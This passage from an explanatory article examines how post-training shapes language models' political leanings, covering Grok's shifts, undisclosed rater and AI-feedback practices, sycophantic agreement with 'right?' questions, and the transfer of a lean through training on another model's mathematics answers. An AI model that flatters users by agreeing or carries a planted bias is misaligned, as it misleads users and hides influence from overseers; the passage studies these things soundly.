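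Grok's answers have only partly followed Musk's aims. The New York Times, in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), found that by July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of 41 political questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. The later audits are also mixed, and Grok's preference for Republicans in Convovo's test seems to have come mostly from its web searches. The hidden text in those requests also suggests that a published system prompt may not include all of a model's instructions.

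### What companies don't publish

Outsiders can't compare the training stages of most commercial models because companies release only the final version. Companies also publish little about who currently rates their models' answers, what instructions the raters follow, or how much of the feedback comes from AI. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues had to classify some models from incomplete public descriptions, and they couldn't link OpenAI's models to its raters because the raters and data behind its commercial products weren't public. The detailed description of InstructGPT's contractors dates from 2022, and there is no reason to assume it fits current models.

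A finding about the training stage at which a trait appears in OLMo may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* covers 106 models and finds that recent leading ones resist the pull to agree when a question ends in "right?". None of the four open pipelines produced this resistance at any stage. The leading companies may therefore use a training step that the open recipes lack, but it can't be identified from the study's results.

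The origin of a model's position is even harder to trace when the model was trained on example answers from other companies' models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, researchers gave Llama models a political, religious or educational lean and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, one of them school mathematics. Smaller models trained only on those answers picked up some of the lean, even when they belonged to a different model family. A developer could therefore pass on another model's position by training on its answers to mathematics questions.

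AI feedback also makes it harder to separate the influence of raters from that of rules, because judge models can interpret the same rules differently, as Gaebler and colleagues found with Claude's constitution. Knowing what share of feedback came from AI would therefore be of limited use without knowing which model produced it and what instructions it was given.

A company could let outside auditors put the same political questions to its model after each training stage, without releasing the model. The answers would show when a political lean appeared. To find out whether the raters or their instructions had caused it, the company would have to change one of the two, collect new ratings, and train the model again.
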